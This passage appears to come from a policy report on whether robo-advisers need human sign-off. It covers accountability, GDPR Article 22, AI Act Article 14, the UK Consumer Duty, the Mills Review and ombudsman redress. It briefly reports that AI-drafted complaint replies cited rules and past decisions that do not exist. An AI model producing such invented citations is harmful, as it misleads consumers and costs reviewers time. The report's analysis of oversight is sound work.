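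Surveys suggest that mixed arrangements are already common in finance, but few surveys separate advice from other uses of AI. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their AI uses, including 13% that were semi-autonomous, with people overseeing critical or ambiguous decisions, and only 2% that were fully autonomous. These figures are old and include uses such as fraud detection. According to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, the Bank and the FCA have been working on an update.

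For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (2026) surveyed 628 organisations between October 2025 and January 2026, including 352 financial firms. Among those that answered, 34% of fintechs and 37% of traditional institutions were at least piloting AI in professional financial advice. Across all uses, 52% of firms were at least piloting agentic AI. More firms than regulators (55% compared with 42%) named losing human oversight as a leading risk. Participation was voluntary, so firms that are keen on AI are probably overrepresented.

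Neither survey shows how many robo-advisers require sign-off. Regulators may not know either, since only 24% of those in the Cambridge survey collected data on how widely firms use AI.

Some firms are creating jobs that look more like overseeing a system than reviewing its outputs. Computer Weekly reports that 48% of interviewees in a finance industry survey said their organisations were creating roles for supervisors and coordinators of AI agents. These job titles don't show whether the people who hold them approve individual outputs or watch a dashboard.

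### Moving from sign-off to supervision

For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners, some of them in banking, financial technology and insurance, about using generative AI in software engineering. Keeping a person in the loop to sign off was the default, and many expected to move to on-the-loop oversight as they gained confidence. The researchers argue that the authority a firm gives an AI system should match the firm's ability to test, contain and trace what the system does, and that more autonomy is not always a sign of progress.

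A robo-adviser could stop requiring human sign-off for one group of clients at a time. It might begin with clients who have no warning flags and are saving for a retirement more than ten years away, while keeping sign-off for everyone else. Before making the change for that group, it should have an independent adviser check a random sample of the software's original recommendations to them. The reviewers' own approvals are poor evidence that the advice was sound, because reviewers could have approved every file without reading it.

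By the sampling formula used earlier, if an adviser checked 76 files and found no errors, the firm could be 95% confident that the group's error rate is below 3.9%, provided that the adviser recognises every error. Below that threshold, individual review costs more than it saves, but a rate just under 3.9% would still mean almost 39 unsuitable recommendations in a group of 1,000 clients. The firm would need good rules and monitoring to reduce that number.

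Many firms may not yet be able to do that monitoring. In the Cambridge survey, 65% of the financial firms that answered did not check their AI models for bias or discrimination, and 30% did. If a firm that doesn't check gave up sign-off, it would lose that safeguard before it had monitoring in place.

Drift or a software change could also make the independent adviser's findings out of date. The firm should then restore sign-off for the affected group until it has repeated the checks. It can restore sign-off only if it still has enough reviewers. If the invented firm had cut its team from 40 reviewers to five, those five would have time for about 255 of the day's 2,000 files.

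## Who answers for bad advice?

If the invented client loses £7,200 of her house deposit, the firm is responsible whether or not a reviewer approved the portfolio. Sign-off matters more for the others involved, because it gives the reviewer a responsibility of her own and changes what a senior manager or a software supplier can argue in their defence.

### Four kinds of responsibility

The firm answers for bad advice. A UK client can complain free of charge to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. She can also sue under section 138D of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 if a breach of the suitability rules caused her loss. In the EU, national law determines whether she can sue. None of this depends on whether a person or a program chose the portfolio. The Paypers reports the FCA's view that the firm and its senior managers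 stay responsible even when a third party supplies the AI.

A reviewer's sign-off doesn't change the firm's duty, but it does change the evidence about whether the firm met it. If the reviewer wrote "house purchase in 24 months" and still approved a portfolio with 80% in shares, the firm can't claim that nobody noticed the date. If she had also written that the client had another £100,000 in savings, the record would help the firm.

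**The reviewer** is responsible only because they sign off the advice. The FCA's conduct rules require staff to act with due skill, care and diligence. Where the Consumer Duty applies, staff must also act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. A reviewer who approves 200 files after opening only five has probably broken the first rule, and the FCA can fine individuals for that. The client would normally still claim against the firm. The Canadian model goes further by keeping a registered representative responsible for decisions about each client's money.

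Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, named senior managers answer for each main area of a firm's business and must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches there. The regulators see no need for a separate senior role for AI, so the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the head of operations in many firms. A reviewer's sign-off can count as a reasonable step if the manager has grounds to think it works. If she knows that one reviewer handles 2,000 files a day, the sign-off is closer to evidence that she failed to take reasonable steps.

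**The supplier.** A software supplier usually owes its duties to the firm, under a contract, rather than to the client. Suppose the contract caps the supplier's liability at £100,000. Compensating 60 clients like the invented one would cost £432,000, so the firm would bear at least £332,000 itself. Sign-off could weaken the firm's claim to the other £100,000, because the supplier can argue that its software only produced drafts and that the firm's own reviewer let the error through. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but not purely financial losses, so it would not help the client claim directly from the supplier.

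Some firms have relied on suppliers' assurances without testing them, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, a summary of FCA findings from October 2026. A firm could have found this fault by running a few clients with short horizons through the software before signing the contract, while it still had some bargaining power.

### Does a named reviewer make someone accountable?

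The case for naming a reviewer is that responsibility is otherwise divided among many people. The designer followed the specification, the compliance team approved the method, the supplier met its contract, and each can blame another. A named reviewer has to explain why she approved this portfolio for this client. She also has a personal reason to read the file, and the client can question someone who has looked at the case.

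A reviewer may become a "liability sponge", taking the blame for faults she couldn't see. Chiodo and colleagues warn that this can also keep a faulty system in use. If the invented firm disciplines its reviewer and closes the case, the software will keep averaging risk scores.

They also sort the failures of human-in-the-loop systems into five groups. In the house deposit case, only one of the five is clearly the reviewer's fault.

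| Where the failure lies | Example | Could the reviewer have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | Averaging hides the short horizon | For this client, if she sees the purchase date |
| The process | She has 14 seconds for each file | No |
| The interface | Her screen shows only "growth investor, 3.75" | Only by asking for the original answers |
| The reviewer | She has the date and enough time, but doesn't read the file | Yes |
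| Outside pressure | A rush before the end of the tax year | Hardly |

A log that contains only the reviewer's name and the time of approval isn't enough to establish whether she was careless. A log that also records what her screen displayed, how long the file was open and how many other files she handled that day can clear her or show that she was careless. It may also lead investigators to the manager who set her daily target.

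How much the reviewer can do matters too. Chiodo and colleagues think people who can only let a process continue or halt it may be especially prone to automation bias, fatigue and a lack of courage to object. It would be harsh to hold such a reviewer to the same standard as an adviser who can phone the client and change the portfolio.

The argument for a named reviewer is therefore fairly strong when a mismatch is visible in a single file and the reviewer had the means to find it. It fails for faults like Wealthfront's wash sales, which were not visible in any single file. For those faults, the useful person to name is whoever approved the rule or the software change. A firm can record that person's name without having anyone sign off on individual recommendations, so accountability alone doesn't require a human in the loop.

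### Is a recommendation a "decision" under the GDPR?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article can apply to any type of software, including a written scoring rule or a language model.

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered what counts as a decision. A lender in Germany had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. The judges also wanted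 to close a gap in protection. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the applicant's rights over automated decisions would not apply to SCHUFA, and the lender might not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

Investment advice differs because the client makes the final choice. She may follow the software closely, as most of the German savings bank's customers did, but Article 22 concerns decisions that others make about a person. A personal recommendation that she is free to refuse is probably not such a decision, though some doubt remains because the Court did not consider robo-advice.

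Discretionary management is a stronger candidate. If the software decides to put 80% of a portfolio in shares and buys them, no person makes that decision. Whether the effect is significant enough depends on the case. Exposing most of a house deposit to a fall in share prices might qualify, while a routine £1,200 rebalancing trade almost certainly would not. Automatically refusing someone as a client could raise the same question.

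*SCHUFA* may also matter to suppliers. If a supplier's software scores clients, the firm's reviewers follow nearly every score, and the effect on clients is significant, the supplier might be the one making the decision.

Even where Article 22 applies, it doesn't require human sign-off. A firm may automate a decision that is necessary for a contract with the client, that the law authorises, or to which she has explicitly consented. If the firm relies on the contract or her consent, she can ask for human intervention, give her own view and contest the result. This would give the invented client a right to human review after the firm had bought the shares.

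### What counts as meaningful human involvement?

Under the European data protection authorities' *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is more than a token gesture. The person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

A reviewer who sees only "growth investor, 3.75" would fail the last part of that test. One who can reject a portfolio but not amend it is a borderline case, since she can prevent the outcome but not choose a better one. Chiodo and colleagues criticise both Article 22 and the AI Act's Article 14 for treating human involvement too simply. They suggest that involvement might not count as meaningful if a firm asks its reviewer a long series of questions whose answers make no difference to the portfolio. Showing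 that this is happening, though, requires a close look at how the software works.

How often a reviewer agrees with the software, the kind of measure the German court applied to lenders and low scores, can be misleading when the software is usually right. At the invented firm, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of recommendations unchanged. Over a day of 50 files, someone who approved everything unread would differ from her by one file on average. A regulator would learn far more from reading times, written reasons and the results of planted errors.

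### Does Article 14 of the AI Act apply?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The duty covers only high-risk systems, and Annex III lists most of the uses that qualify. In private finance, it lists two uses: assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance.

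Investment advice is not on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14, on human oversight, does not normally apply to robo-advice. If a service also used AI to decide whether to lend a client money against her portfolio, Article 14 would apply to that part of the service. The European Commission can add uses to the list if they meet the Act's conditions. A service that runs only on rules written by people may not count as an AI system, in which case the Act would not apply to it at all.

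Article 14 does not generally require sign-off either. The exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, a competent overseer with the power to intervene could satisfy the article.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The postponement does not affect the MiFID II suitability rules, which already apply to every robo-adviser.

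### What do UK rules require?

The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including by avoiding foreseeable harm. A client can't sue for a breach of the Duty, though the ombudsman can take it into account. Reviewing files one at a time doesn't show that a firm is meeting the Duty. According to the National Law Review, the FCA expects firms to test outcomes across different kinds of customer and monitor them after launch. The invented firm could have a signed approval for every recommendation and still not know that two-thirds of its clients with short investment horizons held too many shares.

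The Mills Review, which Sheldon Mills led for the FCA and published on 6 July 2026, examines how far these rules can apply as AI does more of the work. Mills describes five roles for a person, from an operator who uses AI as a tool to an observer who watches it act within agreed limits. Sign-off most resembles the fourth role, the approver, who authorises what the AI has prepared, while supervision resembles the fifth, the observer.

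He concludes that the Senior Managers Regime works well for the first three roles. Oversight becomes harder when the person is an approver, and the firm will probably struggle to prove "meaningful human control" when the person is an observer. Sign-off doesn't remove the difficulty, because even if a reviewer authorises every portfolio, a senior manager may be answering for a model she can't explain and that has changed since the firm tested it. No firm that responded to the review argued for changing the regime, but many wanted to know what would count as reasonable steps.

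For delegated services, Mills expects customers to stop approving each action and instead grant a mandate in advance, with limits, that they can withdraw. Discretionary management already works partly this way. Mills doubts that one-time consent is enough for software that keeps making decisions, because customers may be harmed before they notice. A good mandate for the invented client might cap shares at 20% until she buys the house and require fresh consent if the date moves. But if the firm based the mandate on the same questionnaire and set the limit at 80%, the mandate would repeat the mistake even though she had consented to it.

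Most firms have not yet reached the observer stage. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that fully answered the latest Bank of England and FCA survey had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and executed. The figure applies only to those firms and covers all uses of AI, not just robo-advice.

The FCA published its promised good-practice document on 19 October 2026. It contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA wants meaningful human oversight rather than box-ticking, with clear triggers for escalating problems to senior staff. Some firms had deployed AI before deciding who could challenge it, and their staff had no clear way to raise risks when they emerged. The document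 leaves each firm to choose between sign-off and supervision.

UK data protection law has moved away from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A firm can now generally automate significant decisions without first showing that the contract requires it or that the client consented, but it must tell the client about the decision, let her respond, and give her a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, which could affect a robo-adviser that changes a portfolio because a client mentioned an illness.

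The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. A firm whose reviewers approve advice without reading it would therefore still owe clients these safeguards.

### Records and redress

A right to complain is of little use if nobody can reconstruct why the firm gave the advice. In its February response to Mills's consultation, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) asked the FCA to make firms explain clearly to the ombudsman and the consumer how AI contributed to an outcome. It also wanted clearer expectations on record-keeping and on how customers reach a human. Citizens Advice made similar requests for readable records in its *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* and supports a legal right to an explanation.

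Sign-off can help here because a reviewer's note made at the time is often easier to follow than a risk score. But the ombudsman would still need the client's original answers to check the note.

The ombudsman was receiving very few complaints about firms' use of AI at the time, but that is weak evidence that the advice was good. A client may not know that software chose her portfolio, so she would complain about the loss rather than the AI.

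AI has had a more visible effect on how people complain. From a small early sample, the Financial Ombudsman Service estimated that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of replies to its initial assessments. Some of these replies were clearer, but others cited rules or past decisions that did not exist, which took staff time to check. Some professional representatives sent about 200 pages in reply to a provisional decision of six to eight pages. The hypothetical client would do better to write a paragraph herself, saying that she needed the money in two years and had told the firm.

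Disputes may become harder to settle when no person took part on either side. The ombudsman gives the example of a consumer's AI agent dealing directly with a firm's chatbot. If a client's agent accepted a portfolio for her, nobody could say what she had understood. The case would depend on the logs and on what she had authorised the agent to do.

### Advice from a general-purpose chatbot

Suppose the invented client asks a general-purpose chatbot, instead of the robo-adviser, what to do with her £30,000. It suggests putting 80% in shares, she buys them through a trading app, and they fall by 30%. She has lost the same £7,200, but no firm assessed whether the investment suited her, no reviewer or overseer was responsible for the advice, and no senior manager has to explain it. The Financial Ombudsman Service regards "advice" from unregulated AI platforms as outside its remit. Mills notes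 that ordinary consumer law may provide redress in some cases, though how well it works depends on the circumstances.

In one survey, about 26% of people trusted language models for financial advice. If a regulated firm put one of these models on its own website and let it recommend portfolios, the firm would owe clients its full suitability duties. A client's protection therefore depends on who offers the model and in what capacity, and she may find it hard to tell either from the conversation.

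Lawyers disagree about whether the chatbots fall outside the rules. Fatchett (2026), a solicitor, argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that the FCA's position, that users of general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice, deserves serious scrutiny. In *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026), the Gibraltar law firm Hassans leaves open whether such tools give advice "by way of business", one of the conditions for regulation. Its lawyers think that regulating every general-purpose model would be unworkable and would probably lead the tools to refuse questions about money. They also reject leaving things as they are, and ask whether regulators could first grant permission for a narrow set of products or customers.

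Mills recommended that the FCA review this boundary within three to six months, so by 6 January 2027 at the latest. The FCA does not appear to have published the review yet, and Hassans still described it as something to watch for on 4 November 2026. The FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said in October that the answer was "not simply to expand our remit, but to make the existing boundary clearer", according to COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice*. Legal 500 reports that Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told MPs the same month that the boundary might eventually have to move, but that this was a question for society and Parliament.

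For now, the FCA is asking AI providers for clear and consistent disclaimers. A good disclaimer could correct users' belief that someone will compensate them for bad advice. But the invented client wouldn't learn from it that two years is too short to hold 80% in shares, and she would already have to know that to ask the chatbot about it.
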